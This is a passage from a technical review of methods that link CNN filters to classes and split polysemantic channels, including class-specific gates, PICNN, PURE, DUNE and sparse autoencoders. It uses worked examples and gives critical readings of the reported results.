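To compare filters for different classes, Liang and colleagues trained two more networks with gates they set by hand. They first examined 20 gated ResNet-20s and found that each class typically had about six filters to itself, while about four were shared. They then gave each of the ten classes six filters and let every class use the other four. They gave an AlexNet 25 filters per class and six shared ones.

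This fixed matrix for the ResNet-20 has a density of (60 + 4 × 10)/640 = 0.156. The 20 networks behind it presumably had a looser density limit than the main CIFAR-10 network, whose density was too low for four shared filters.

The researchers measured the correlation between two filters as the cosine similarity of their weights, which is 0 when the weights are at right angles. In the ordinary networks, correlated pairs appeared throughout the layer. With fixed gates, they appeared mostly among filters for the same class, and filters for different classes were nearly uncorrelated. The appendix predicts this result, because a filter that must respond to cars needs weights that match the features of cars, while one that must ignore cars needs weights at right angles to those features.

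Liang and colleagues also picked the filters most active on each class and averaged the correlations between the groups for different classes. The average in the networks with gates was about half that in the ordinary networks. Part of this drop may come from the groups having fewer members in common, because the measure depends on both how many filters two classes share and how similar their separate filters are. If the six most active filters for cars and the six for trucks have three in common, each of those three has a correlation of 1 with itself, which adds 3/36 = 0.083 to the average of the 36 pairs.

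In a further check that did not depend on choosing the most active filters, Liang and colleagues clustered the images by their average activations, without using the labels. With fixed gates, each cluster's centre had high values for a block of filters that closely matched one class's row of gates. The ordinary network's centres had no such blocks.

### Locating objects

A filter that responds to one class should be active on the object and not on its surroundings. Liang and colleagues tested this on the six kinds of animal, using the two ResNet-152s. To outline an animal with a single filter, they marked the positions where the filter's activation was in the top 30 per cent of its activations on the test images. They also outlined animals using all the filters, weighting each feature map by the classifier's weight for the class.

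The measures were the average intersection over union (IoU) with the animal's true outline and the share of images where it reached at least 0.3. For cats, the results were:

| Outline from | Average IoU, ordinary | Average IoU, gated | Share at 0.3 or more, ordinary | Share at 0.3 or more, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 0.382 | 0.467 | 70% | 86% |
| All filters | 0.368 | 0.403 | 78% | 84% |

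A third technique, which marks the pixels that most affect a filter's activation, raised the average IoU for cats from 0.257 to 0.288 and also raised it for most of the other animals.

The researchers cropped the photographs around the animals, which makes these scores easier to reach. If a cat fills 40 per cent of a cropped picture, marking the whole picture gives an IoU of 0.4. The cropping doesn't explain the difference between the networks, which were given the same pictures, but it means a score of 0.467 is not strong evidence of a precise outline.

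The test also favours filters that cover a whole animal. A perfect filter for cats' ears would score low because ears are a small part of a cat. Better scores therefore mean that filters match the class more closely, which is not the aim of the part-filter method.

### Detecting adversarial images

An adversarial image is one altered to make a network misclassify it. Its activations resemble those of the original class in the early layers and those of the wrong class in the later layers. Liang and colleagues expected this mismatch to be easier to detect if the last layer's filters indicated the class more clearly.

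They trained a random forest, a classifier built from many decision trees, to separate adversarial images from normal ones using the average activations of every convolutional layer. The adversarial images came from three standard attacks on the CIFAR-10 networks. Against the attack known as CW, the average error rate over five runs was:

| Training images per class | Ordinary network | Gated network |
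|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7.33% | 7.03% |
| 1,000 | 6.76% | 6.18% |
| 2,000 | 6.46% | 5.87% |

The improvement is consistent but small, and the gated network's detector still needed about 1,000 images per class to do better than the ordinary network's detector did with 2,000. The detector is also a separate classifier, so detecting an attack does not stop the network itself from giving the wrong answer.

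In a small test of resistance in the appendix, an attack that changes a single pixel succeeded on 14 per cent of images with the ordinary network and 2 per cent with the gated one. For an attack that searches for several pixels to change, the figures were 15 and 2 per cent. Both attacks use only the network's output probabilities, so a network whose probabilities give the search little guidance could resist them and still be vulnerable to an attacker who knows its weights. Liang and colleagues guess that gating increases the distances within classes and decreases those between classes, and say that this needs further checking. They may have swapped the two by mistake, since such changes would normally make classes easier to confuse. Part filters made networks slightly easier to fool, but Zhang and colleagues tested them with different attacks and images.

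### Sampling a cluster for each class

PICNN also has two paths that share the same filters and classifier. Guo and colleagues call the ordinary one the discrimination pathway and the other the interpretation pathway. In the interpretation pathway, the classifier sees only a cluster of filters for one class. The loss is

loss = L(discrimination) + λ × L(interpretation)

where both terms are classification losses and λ was 2 in the main experiments. The second term is low only if a cluster contains enough information to recognise its class.

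The network stores a probability, p(c, k), that filter k belongs to the cluster for class c. Each time an image passes through, the network sets each filter's gate, z(k), to 1 with probability p(c, k) and to 0 otherwise, independently of the other filters. This is called Bernoulli sampling. If the probabilities for cars are 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the most likely cluster is filters 1 and 2, which comes up with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.58.

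Each filter is either fully open or fully closed for a given image, whereas Liang and colleagues use partial gates. A filter useful for both cars and trucks can have a high probability for each class.

### Getting gradients through a random draw

A network learns by calculating how a small change in each number would change the loss. A random draw gets in the way, because a slightly higher probability usually leaves the outcome of a particular draw unchanged. Guo and colleagues get round this by rewriting the draw. They choose a random number ε between 0 and 1 and set

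z(k) = p(c, k) + η(k)

where η(k) = 1 − p(c, k) if p(c, k) ≥ ε, and η(k) = −p(c, k) otherwise

With p = 0.7 and ε = 0.4, η is 0.3 and the gate is 1. With ε = 0.9, η is −0.7 and the gate is 0. ε is at most 0.7 in 70 per cent of draws, so the gate opens with probability p.

Training treats η as a constant when calculating the gradient, so a 0.01 rise in the probability p counts as a 0.01 rise in the gate. The network can then adjust its probabilities in the same way as its other weights. The gradient is approximate because η depends on p.

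A simple loss shows the error in the approximate slope. Suppose the loss is z², where z is 1 if the gate is open and 0 if it is closed. The average loss is then p, the probability that the gate is open, so the true slope with respect to p is 1. The approximate slope is 2z, which averages 2p. It has the right sign, but it is too large at p = 0.9, where it averages 1.8, and too small at p = 0.1, where it averages 0.2.

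Guo and colleagues chose this approach partly because Gumbel-Softmax, an existing way to approximate such choices, introduces bias. Their proof shows that the gates follow the intended probabilities, but not that the gradients are unbiased, so support for the method has to come from experiments.

### How the true label leaks into the prediction

Choosing a cluster by the image's true class lets the network infer that class from the pattern of open gates. Guo and colleagues call this shortcut label leakage.

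Suppose a network has one filter for each of three classes, and each filter has a classifier weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the others. If all three filters have an activation of 5 for every image, they contain no information about the image. Every class scores 5 on the ordinary path, so the network can only guess.

For a photograph of a car, gates set according to the true label let only the car filter's output through. The scores are now 5 for car and 0 for truck and dog, and the softmax gives car a probability of e⁵/(e⁵ + 2) = 98.7 per cent. Every photograph of a truck or dog gives the same result for its own class. The gated loss is only 0.013, even though the filters have learned nothing about images.

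When Guo and colleagues used true labels to choose the clusters, the interpretation loss quickly fell to zero in the same way. They replaced the true label with a pseudo-label, drawn at random from the probabilities that the discrimination pathway gives to each class. If these are 0.6 for car, 0.3 for truck and 0.1 for dog, the image passes through the car cluster 60 per cent of the time and the truck cluster 30 per cent of the time. (They rewrite this draw as they do the draw for the gates, so that gradients can pass through it as well.)

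In the example, the discrimination pathway gives each class a probability of one third, so the pseudo-label is wrong two times out of three. When a car image passes through the truck cluster, the interpretation pathway gives car a probability of less than 1 per cent, and the loss is 5.01. The average loss becomes (0.013 + 2 × 5.01)/3 = 3.35. The shortcut is now worse than giving every class an equal probability, which would produce a loss of ln 3 = 1.10.

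The pseudo-label depends only on the image and the network, so the gates can no longer add information beyond what the network computes from the image. As the network becomes more accurate, the pseudo-label matches the true label more often. The interpretation pathway then gets the right cluster for most images, but only because the discrimination pathway has classified them correctly.

The Class-Specific Gate also chooses its gates by the true label, so its gated loss allows the same shortcut. This label leak cannot have inflated the reported accuracies, because Liang and colleagues test only the standard path. It could make filters less specialised, since the gated loss can be low even if the filters respond to every class. Training the standard path limits this problem, because the filters must then contain enough information to separate the classes without gates.

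### Three accuracies

In addition to the mutual information score, Guo and colleagues measure accuracy with all the filters, with only the filters in the cluster for a class, and with all the filters except that cluster. If classes depend on separate clusters, accuracy should be about the same with only the class's cluster as with all the filters, and it should be low when that cluster is removed.

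These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Measure | Standard network | PICNN |
|---|---|---|
| All filters | 0.952 | 0.951 |
| Own cluster only | 0.588 | 0.948 |
| All but own cluster | 0.950 | 0.333 |
| Mutual information score | 0.191 | 0.243 |

PICNN classifies images almost as accurately with only the cluster of filters for their class as with the whole layer. Removing that cluster lowers accuracy to 0.333. Accuracy should fall close to zero if only those filters carried information about the class, so the separation is incomplete. The mutual information score rose from 59 to 75 per cent of the maximum for ten classes.

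The standard network had no clusters, so Guo and colleagues drew them from a randomly initialised table of probabilities. Removing a random set of filters is a weak test of whether the network depends on some smaller set. Bau and colleagues' experiment on ski resorts suggests that choosing filters by their importance would have narrowed the gap between the two networks, especially in accuracy with the cluster removed. The results are good evidence that PICNN's learned clusters matter to their classes, but they exaggerate the contrast with an ordinary network.

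A network can also score well on these measures when its filters respond to every class. In the three-filter network, suppose each filter has an activation of 15 for its own class and 10 for the others. For an image of a car, the car class then scores 15 and the other two classes score 10 each with all the filters. With the car filter alone, the scores are 15, 0 and 0. Without the car filter, the car class scores 0 and the other two still score 10, so the image is misclassified. The three accuracies are therefore 1, 1 and 0, and the mutual information score reaches its maximum. Yet each filter responds two-thirds as strongly to other classes as to its own, and its class selectivity index is (15 − 10)/(15 + 10) = 0.2.

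The accuracies therefore measure which filters the classifier relies on for a class, not how weakly those filters respond to other classes. Knowing which filters the classifier relies on may matter more for removing or repairing a class, but inferring what an image contains from an active filter requires knowing how weakly that filter responds to other classes.

Guo and colleagues also varied λ, the weight given to the interpretation pathway, from 0 to 10. As λ rose, accuracy without the cluster fell steadily, which shows that the network depended more on its clusters. Accuracy with all the filters stayed about the same on this dataset. They used 128 filters for the ten classes, or 12.8 per class, and PICNN kept its advantage over the standard network at the other ratios they tried.

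The researchers compared Grad-CAM heatmaps from a class's cluster of filters with heatmaps from the remaining filters, using example images of animals. With PICNN, the cluster usually highlighted the animal, and sometimes more of it than all the filters together did. The remaining filters mostly highlighted surroundings such as grass and roads. In the standard network, the heatmaps barely differed, though its clusters were random here too.

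### Sharing, cost and use on new images

The two methods differ in several choices that affect what a user can do with them:

| | Class-Specific Gate | PICNN |
|---|---|---|
| Link between a filter and a class | A gate from 0 to 1 | A probability from 0 to 1 |
| What selects the row for an image | Its true class | A class drawn from the network's own prediction |
| Limit on sharing | A limit on the sum of the gates | No explicit limit |
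| Training schedule | One path per epoch | Both paths on every batch |
| Paths available for a new image | The standard path | Both paths |

Liang and colleagues can control sharing directly by changing the limit g, but they have to choose its value. PICNN has one cluster for each class, but its draws are independent, so a filter can belong to several clusters or to none. Its loss also doesn't penalize large clusters. If every probability were 1, each cluster would include the whole layer and the two pathways would give identical predictions.

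Training can still shrink the clusters. Once the network classifies most images correctly, removing filters that count against the predicted class makes the interpretation pathway more confident in the right answer and lowers its loss. A cargo-bed filter would therefore tend to leave the car cluster. A wheel filter supports cars and trucks equally and helps rule out dogs, so it could remain in both vehicle clusters. Whether classes share a filter in PICNN depends on what helps classification, and no setting limits sharing directly.

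Neither method needs much extra computation. The Class-Specific Gate uses one path per epoch, and multiplying the feature maps by gates takes little work, although Liang and colleagues do not report running times. PICNN runs the convolutional layers once per image and the classifier twice. On four large networks, including a vision transformer, it increased training time by at most 1 per cent and testing time by 0.7 to 4.6 per cent. Someone who needs only the prediction can leave out the interpretation pathway and avoid the extra testing time.

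PICNN's main practical advantage is that its clusters can be used on new images. The network can predict a class, select that class's cluster, and check whether the cluster alone supports that prediction. One could apply the Class-Specific Gate's row for the predicted class in a similar way, but Liang and colleagues did not design or test their network for this. Their gate matrix is more useful for describing the trained filters.

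If the prediction is wrong, PICNN usually selects the wrong cluster too. An explanation based on that cluster can show what led the network to its answer, but it does not reveal the mistake. Each cluster is also labelled only by class, so someone still has to work out whether its filters respond to wheels, windscreens or the road.

### Related work in 2025 and 2026

In their 2025 survey, Ji and colleagues cite the Class-Specific Gate as an example of interpretable filters, a group of methods that constrain filters to match concepts people understand. More recent research has sought other ways to connect filters with classes.

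Chouman and colleagues assign filters to classes after training and use each filter only for its top class. One filter in their CIFAR-10 network had a selectivity of 0.92 for dogs and 0.31 for cats, so they assign it to dogs.

In a gate matrix, the rule puts a 1 in the dog row for that filter and a 0 in every other row, which gives the minimum density of 1/C. The rule needs no retraining, but the filter still responds to cats. The Class-Specific Gate is designed to change the filter itself so that the matrix describes it more accurately.

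Farvardin and Chapman went back to fixed assignments in their Feature-Align CNN. They distinguish disentanglement, which extracts concepts from mixed features without supervision, from class attribution, which uses labels to relate features to classes. The Class-Specific Gate and PICNN aim to reduce entanglement, but both are class attribution methods. The Feature-Align CNN is related to these two methods but doesn't directly succeed either. Its fixed assignments are less flexible than learned ones, but its design aims to keep channels linked to their classes throughout the network, whereas the two learned methods each act on one layer and allow the layers below it to mix classes.

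## Splitting mixed channels after training

The Class-Specific Gate and PICNN shape filters during training, so they cannot help someone who has a trained network and wants to keep its predictions exactly as they are. Other methods start from the trained network and separate the concepts that its channels mix. Three of them, including PURE and DUNE, rely on the observation that different concepts usually reach the same channel through different channels of the previous layer.

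### Different routes into one channel

Before the rectifier, a channel's activation is a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, plus a constant. Each term in the sum is the contribution of one earlier channel. Take an invented channel that responds to both wheels and dogs' ears, with a constant of zero and four inputs:

| Earlier channel | Weight | Activation on a wheel | Contribution | Activation on an ear | Contribution |
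|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal rim | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Fur | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Dark patch | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Plain background | −2 | 2 | −4 | 2 | −4 |
| Total | | | 4 | | 4 |

The channel's activation is 4 in both cases, so it can't be used to tell whether the photograph shows the wheel or the ear. The contributions can, because the rim channel contributes for the wheel and the fur channel for the ear. The cosine similarity of the two lists of contributions is (2×2 + 4×4)/56 = 0.36, whereas for two similar photographs of wheels it would be close to 1.

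The observation is a rule of thumb, because two unrelated concepts could share most of their inputs, and a single concept could use two different sets of inputs, for instance if wheels look different from the front and from the side.

### Labelling activations without adding channels

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues introduced PURE in 2024. It collects the images that activate a channel most, identifies which earlier channels were responsible for each activation, and clusters the activations by these patterns of earlier channels. A new activation then gets the label of the cluster with the most similar pattern. Once a person had named the clusters, PURE would label one activation of 4 in the example as "wheel" and the other as "ear".

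This tells an analyst what each activation means, but the sorting happens outside the network, which still calculates one mixed number and has no separate wheel channel. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, call this a "virtual" disentanglement and point out that it rules out some standard tools. Feature visualisation, for example, adjusts an artificial image step by step to make a channel more active, so it needs an actual channel to work on. For the same reason, an analyst can't ablate the wheel part of the channel without also ablating the ear part.

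PURE does not change the network, so it cannot harm accuracy. However, it forms its clusters with k-means, which needs the number of clusters in advance (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026, *DUNE*), so someone must first decide how many meanings a channel has.

### A test for polysemantic channels

Hesse and colleagues build the split into the network itself. They first look for channels that are relevant to at least two classes. For each image, they multiply a channel's activations by the gradient of the class score, which is how much the score would rise per unit of extra activation, and add up the products over all positions. A channel is relevant to a class if it accounts for more than 3 per cent of the layer's total on more than 75 per cent of the class's training images. This standard is demanding because the layer they studied, the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, has 2,048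 channels, so 3 per cent is about 60 times an even share.

A channel may matter to two classes simply because they have something in common, as two breeds of dog do. To rule this out, Hesse and colleagues calculate an average relevance vector for each class. The vector lists how much each channel in the previous layer contributes, on average, to the channel under test. If the cosine similarity between the two classes' vectors is below 0.5, they count the channel as polysemantic.

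They chose 0.5 by comparing the cosine similarities with distances in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Almost all class pairs with a similarity below 0.5 were far apart in meaning. This reasonably supports the threshold, though unrelated classes can still share a visual feature, such as a round shape.

The test depends on class labels, so it cannot detect mixing within a class, such as a channel that responds to both the head and the tail of one animal. It also misses any concept that contributes too little to a class to pass the 3 per cent rule.

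### Two new channels and a residual

To split a polysemantic channel, Hesse and colleagues insert an extra layer just before it. The extra layer holds three channels in its place, each with a copy of its incoming weights from which they delete some connections:

- The first new channel loses the inputs that matter mainly to the second concept.
- The second new channel loses the inputs that matter mainly to the first concept.
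- The residual channel loses both sets and keeps only the shared inputs.

An input i counts as mattering mainly to the second concept if

ρ × (relevance of i to concept 2) > relevance of i to concept 1

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1. A smaller ρ requires a clearer difference. The method picks the value that best separates the two new channels on training images.

The original channel then receives the first new channel plus the second, minus the residual. The subtraction is necessary because both new channels contain the shared inputs, which would otherwise count twice. In the invented example, the dark patch and the plain background are shared, and the three channels have these activations:

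| New channel | Inputs it keeps | On a wheel | On an ear |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Rim, dark patch, background | 4 | −2 |
| Second | Fur, dark patch, background | −2 | 4 |
| Residual | Dark patch, background | −2 | −2 |

For the wheel, 4 + (−2) − (−2) = 4, the original activation. This works only if the new channels pass on negative values, so any rectifier must come after the recombination.

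### Digital clocks and cauliflowers

Channel 1660 of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet is relevant to the classes "digital clock" and "cauliflower". Its two average relevance vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.47, just below the threshold. Hesse and colleagues split the channel using training images and tested the result on validation images. The first new channel behaved much like the original on photographs of digital clocks and was mostly inactive on photographs of cauliflowers, while the second did the opposite.

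Feature visualisation also became clearer. The artificial image for the original channel contained both cauliflower patterns and parts of clocks, while the images for the new channels mostly showed one or the other. The clock channel's image still had faint cauliflower patterns, possibly because the two channels still share many inputs.

Hesse and colleagues then split every channel in the layer that failed their test. These are the average activations of the new channels, as a percentage of the original channel's activation:

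| Images of | First new channel | Second new channel | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| First concept | 114% | −9% | 0% |
| Second concept | −21% | 125% | 0% |

The separation is strong, and it held on images that played no part in constructing the split. (The paper's text swaps the two negative figures, but its table is the more plausible version, because each row then adds up to nearly 100 per cent.)

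If the split reproduced the original channel exactly, the rows would add up to 100 per cent, but they add up to 105 and 104. The printed rule for deleting inputs may explain the excess. In the invented example, the plain background has a relevance of −4 to both concepts. If ρ is 0.5, then 0.5 × (−4) = −2, which is greater than −4, so the rule assigns the background to each concept and deletes it from all three channels. The recombined activation for a wheel would then be 8 instead of 4. Unless the researchers' code treats negative relevances differently, the split is not quite as exact as they claim. They do not report the modified network's accuracy, which would have shown whether the error matters.

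Hesse and colleagues measured the residual only on images of the two classes that the split was designed for. Its average there was zero, and they conclude that it carries very little information and needs no explanation. But a third concept in the same channel would show up on other images.

They describe the work as a proof of concept. They picked the thresholds by hand, tested one layer of one network, and split each channel into only two concepts, though they expect that repeating the procedure would separate more.

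### Splitting without class labels

Hesse and two of his co-authors also worked on DUNE, which removes the need for class labels and for a residual. For each channel, DUNE collects the positions in a set of images where the channel is most active. At each of these positions, it calculates a contribution vector:

c = W ⊙ q

Here q is the list of the previous layer's activations, W is the channel's list of weights, and ⊙ means multiplying them entry by entry. The contribution columns in the first table are two such vectors. DUNE rescales each vector to length 1 so that only the route matters, not the strength of the activation.

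It then clusters the vectors with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups densely packed points and leaves out ambiguous ones. HDBSCAN determines the number of clusters from the data, so a channel with a single cluster stays whole, while others split into as many as eight subunits in the examples Bağcı and colleagues show. The weighted average of each cluster's vectors, again rescaled to length 1, represents that cluster's route.

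The last step divides the channel's weights among the subunits. If an input's contribution to one cluster is clearly larger than to the others, that cluster's subunit gets the whole weight. A contribution is clearly larger if its absolute value, multiplied by ρ, still exceeds the others. A small group of subunits can also share the weight if the input contributes clearly more to their clusters than to the rest. Otherwise, every subunit gets an equal part.

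Suppose the wheel and the ear in the invented example each represent a cluster, and ρ is 0.5. Both contribution vectors have a length of √56 = 7.48, so the rescaled contribution of the rim is 6/7.48 = 0.80 for the wheel and 0 for the ear. Since 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40 is greater than 0, the wheel subunit gets the whole rim weight. By the same calculation, the ear subunit gets the fur weight. The dark patch contributes 0.27 to both and the background −0.53 to both, so the subunits split these weights equally:

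| Earlier channel | Original weight | Wheel subunit | Ear subunit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal rim | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fur | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Dark patch | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Plain background | −2 | −1 | −1 |

On the wheel, the wheel subunit's activation is 2×3 + 0.5×2 − 1×2 = 5, and the ear subunit's is 0.5×2 − 1×2 = −1. Their sum is 4, as before. The weights in each row add up to the original weight, so the subunits' activations add up to the original activation for every image, including images unlike any in the clusters. DUNE divides the channel's constant among the subunits in a similar way. Comparing contributions without their signs also avoids the 2025 rule's problem with negative relevances.

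The network sums the subunits before the next layer, so that layer receives the same mixed value as it did before the split. DUNE makes the mixture visible and adjustable, but the rest of the network still depends on it just as much.

### How sparse autoencoders separate features

Researchers more often separate mixed activations with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a larger set of features. If h is the list of activations at one position, a basic version calculates

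z = ReLU(E·h + e) and ĥ = D·z + d

where z is the list of feature activations and ĥ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the constants e and d to minimise

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of z)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second encourages the autoencoder to use few features at a time. This sparsity suits superposition, which works best when few features occur together.

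Suppose a layer has two channels with activations (3, 4), and the autoencoder has learned features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild the activations from 3 of the first feature and 4 of the second, with a sparsity penalty of 7λ, or from 5 of the third alone, with a penalty of 5λ. Training therefore favours the third feature, which is correct if one thing caused both activations but not if two separate things happened to occur together.

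Unlike DUNE's subunits, the features only approximate the original activations. If the network continues from the reconstruction, its predictions can change.

### DUNE and sparse autoencoders on a vision transformer

Bağcı and colleagues compared DUNE with several sparse autoencoders on DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. Each method could produce about eight times as many features as the layer had neurons. They measured how clear the features were in three ways:

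- Coherence is the average similarity between the 100 images that activate a feature most, according to DINOv2's own representation of them.
- Predictability is the correlation, as a percentage, between a feature's activation on new images and the activation predicted from a single concept.
- The judges' score is the share of comparisons a method won when three vision-language models looked at the top nine images for two features and chose the more coherent set.

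The table also gives ImageNet accuracy using the rebuilt activations, and the share of the original activations' variance that each method reproduced. It includes the three autoencoders that came closest to DUNE on these measures, and semi-NMF, which approximates the activations as sums of learned directions.

| Method | Coherence | Predictability | Judges | Accuracy | Variance reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
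| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 | 42.8% | 84.3% | 100% |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 57.0% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 51.6 | 33.0 | 55.8% | 81.3% | 84.8% |
| Matryoshka autoencoder | 52.1 | 30.2 | 49.2% | 82.1% | 88.7% |
| Semi-NMF | 51.2 | 25.7 | 78.1% | 78.3% | 57.2% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 66.9% | 84.3% | 100% |

DUNE is the only method here that made the units clearer without losing any accuracy. Its lead in predictability is small, though, and a correlation of 0.34 is weak, so one concept predicts fairly little of how the average subunit behaves across ordinary images. The judges preferred semi-NMF, but it reproduced only 57 per cent of the variance and lost 6 points of accuracy.

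Coherence is the least reliable of the three measures, because a method can score well by grouping activations in the same space the score uses to compare them. When Bağcı and colleagues clustered the layer's raw activations instead of the contributions, coherence rose to 80.1 but predictability fell to 25.7. A more useful check, dividing each neuron's weights at random, gave a coherence of 35.7 and a predictability of 13.4, close to the original neurons' scores. DUNE's improvement therefore comes from following the routes, not from having more units.

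The researchers also report that DUNE is more stable than the autoencoders. Its subunits were 91.7 per cent similar on average across repeated runs, against 86.9 per cent for the best autoencoder and about 13 per cent for the worst. The comparison is uneven because each autoencoder started from different random weights in each run, while DUNE has no random start and repeated the same calculation. DUNE's subunits also had to match only within the same original neuron.

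Explicit subunits can be ablated. Bağcı and colleagues tried to remove one object from the captions of LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images, without disturbing the rest. They set to zero all the subunits that had supported a "yes" when they asked the model whether the object was there. The object disappeared from 69 per cent of captions, and 56 per cent of the other objects stayed. Zeroing original neurons instead removed the object from only 19 per cent of captions, though 78 per cent of the other objects stayed. When the two shares are multiplied to give a score out of 100, DUNE's best setting scored 38.9 and the best setting of any autoencoder scored 31.9, a smaller gap than the one between DUNE and the original neurons.

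### Weaker results on a convolutional network

The appendix repeats the comparison on ConvNeXtV2-Base, a modern CNN, with the four strongest autoencoders. Here the judges' column gives each method's rank among the six:

| Method | Coherence | Predictability | Judges' rank | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original channels | 9.9 | 18.2 | 6 | 86.74% |
| BatchTopK autoencoder | 25.7 | 29.8 | 1 | 86.70% |
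| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 30.4 | 33.0 | 2 | 86.69% |
| Matryoshka autoencoder | 23.4 | 27.5 | 3 | 86.67% |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 17.4 | 19.1 | 5 | 86.66% |
| DUNE | 32.7 | 18.5 | 4 | 86.74% |

DUNE had the best coherence, but its subunits were barely more predictable than the original channels, and the judges preferred three of the autoencoders. DUNE's main advantage is that it leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, but this made little difference to accuracy, since no autoencoder lost more than 0.08 points. The autoencoders reproduced only 74 to 85 per cent of the variance in the activations, however, which is a reason to choose DUNE when the network must behave identically. For someone who mainly wants clear features from this CNN, the BatchTopK or Matching Pursuit autoencoder would be better.

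DUNE as published covers linear layers and one-by-one convolutional filters. This includes the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 but not those of VGG-16 or ResNet-18, which have three-by-three filters. The method would need extending to cover these larger filters, because each contribution comes from a combination of an earlier channel and a neighbouring position.

Bağcı and colleagues also acknowledge that DUNE splits each channel separately, so subunits from different channels can represent the same concept. If 20 channels respond partly to wheels, DUNE may produce 20 wheel subunits. Merging or removing the duplicates would make the layer easier to read, but the subunits would no longer add up exactly to the original channels. The duplicates also matter for the other half of filter-class entanglement, in which one class depends on many channels, because that class now depends on at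 least as many subunits.

The subunits are also dense, meaning that most have some activation on most images, and many of these activations are negative. For example, the ear subunit's activation of −1 on a wheel comes only from its share of the common inputs, so it doesn't mean in any useful sense that the photograph lacks an ear. Sparse autoencoders avoid such activations by keeping most features at zero. DUNE is also slow to set up, taking 26 to 30 hours on one graphics processor for a single layer of DINOv2, though it adds little to the running time afterwards.

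### Sparse autoencoders on images of neurons

In *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to a CNN that classifies images of neurons. They grew the neurons from the stem cells of healthy people and of patients with one of three genetic forms of Parkinson's disease. They stained the nuclei, mitochondria and lysosomes (the parts of a cell that break down waste), and trained the CNN on more than 100,000 images to tell the four groups apart.

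Park and colleagues trained the autoencoders on activations from a late layer with 512 channels, treating each position as a separate example. They varied the number of features and the sparsity weight λ. To measure accuracy, they trained a linear classifier on the features. A linear classifier trained on the original channels reached 90.3 per cent.

| Features | λ | Active at once, on average | Ever active | Variance not reproduced | Accuracy |
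|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 800 | 2.7 | 1,021 | 73% | 88.5% |
| 2,048 | 800 | 4.2 | 2,035 | 53% | 89.6% |
| 8,192 | 800 | 9.8 | 3,733 | 30% | 89.9% |
| 4,096 | 200 | 13.2 | 3,850 | 24% | 89.5% |
| 4,096 | 3,200 | 2.9 | 3,866 | 72% | 88.2% |

The table omits the setting with 4,096 features and a λ of 800 because the paper lists two different accuracies for it. Reconstruction improves with more features and worsens with a higher λ. Adding features has diminishing returns, since more than half of the 8,192 features never became active.

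In the examples shown, single channels of the CNN responded to both mitochondria and lysosomes, while single autoencoder features responded to one structure, such as the nuclear envelope. The researchers used the highest λ for this analysis, and at that setting the autoencoder reproduced only 28 per cent of the variance. Accuracy fell by only two points, so the features kept most of what the classifier needed, but an analyst who inspected only those features could miss much of what the original channels respond to.

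Park and colleagues also found that the features predicted how many cells in an image were dying better than the original channels did, although the CNN had never received the stain for dead cells as input. For one of the mutations, the share of variance explained rose from 0.288 to 0.345. They take this as evidence that superposition had distorted the CNN's representation. But the improvement could simply come from the number of inputs. The linear model that made the predictions used thousands of features instead of 512 channels, and more inputs can help such a model whether or not each one has a single meaning.

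### Extracting a route for each class

All of these methods look inside one layer. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Architecture Disentanglement for Deep Neural Networks*, instead search the whole network for the filters that one class needs. They freeze the trained weights and give every filter an adjustable number μ between 0 and 1, which multiplies its feature map. For each layer, the loss is

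β × (μ·r)² + (r − μ·r)²

summed over the layer's activations r, and a classification loss for the chosen class is added at the end of the network. The first term pushes filters towards zero, and the second pushes them to keep their original output. After training, filters with a μ above 0.5 form the route for that class, and the method drops the rest.

For any active filter, the sum of the two terms in the formula is smallest when μ = 1/(1 + β), regardless of the size of the filter's activation. Alone, these terms would therefore keep every active filter if β is below 1 and none if β is above 1. Only the classification loss distinguishes the filters to keep from the filters to drop.

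Hu and colleagues extracted routes from VGG-16, ResNet-50 and two other networks. On ImageNet, the original networks had 70 to 90 per cent accuracy on most classes, and the routes raised this to between 90 and 100 per cent. On Places365, accuracy rose from between 40 and 70 per cent to the same range. These gains show very little, because each route was tested only on images of its own class. As the researchers point out, a route can output its class for any image. A "panda" route that always output "panda" would score 100 per cent, which is the same shortcut as the label leakage in PICNN.

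Hu and colleagues therefore ran a second test with pictures made of four photographs from different classes. They ran each picture through the route for one of the four classes and measured how much of the activation fell on that class's photograph. In VGG-16, this share began to rise in the eighth layer and was highest in the last two. In ResNet-50, it peaked before the last layer, which they attribute to skip connections carrying information forward. In DenseNet-121, where every layer connects to many later ones, the share was never high. The routes respond to their own classes, but mainly in the deeper layers and more in some networks than in others.

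The routes also overlap heavily. Hu and colleagues measured the overlap between two routes as the intersection over union of their filters. In the first seven layers of VGG-16 it was roughly 90 per cent or more, as one would expect of filters for edges and colours. On ImageNet, the average overlap was somewhat higher for pairs of classes that the network confused:

| Network | Classes the network confused | Other pairs of classes |
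|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.6% | 73.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 59.4% | 57.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 53.4% | 51.4% |
| DARTS-Net | 60.0% | 53.0% |

The difference has the same direction in all four networks and on Places365, so similar routes may be related to confusion between classes. But the difference is small compared with the overlap between classes that the network rarely confuses. Extracting a route does not change the filters, so a filter that responds to both wheels and dogs' ears appears in the routes for both cars and dogs.

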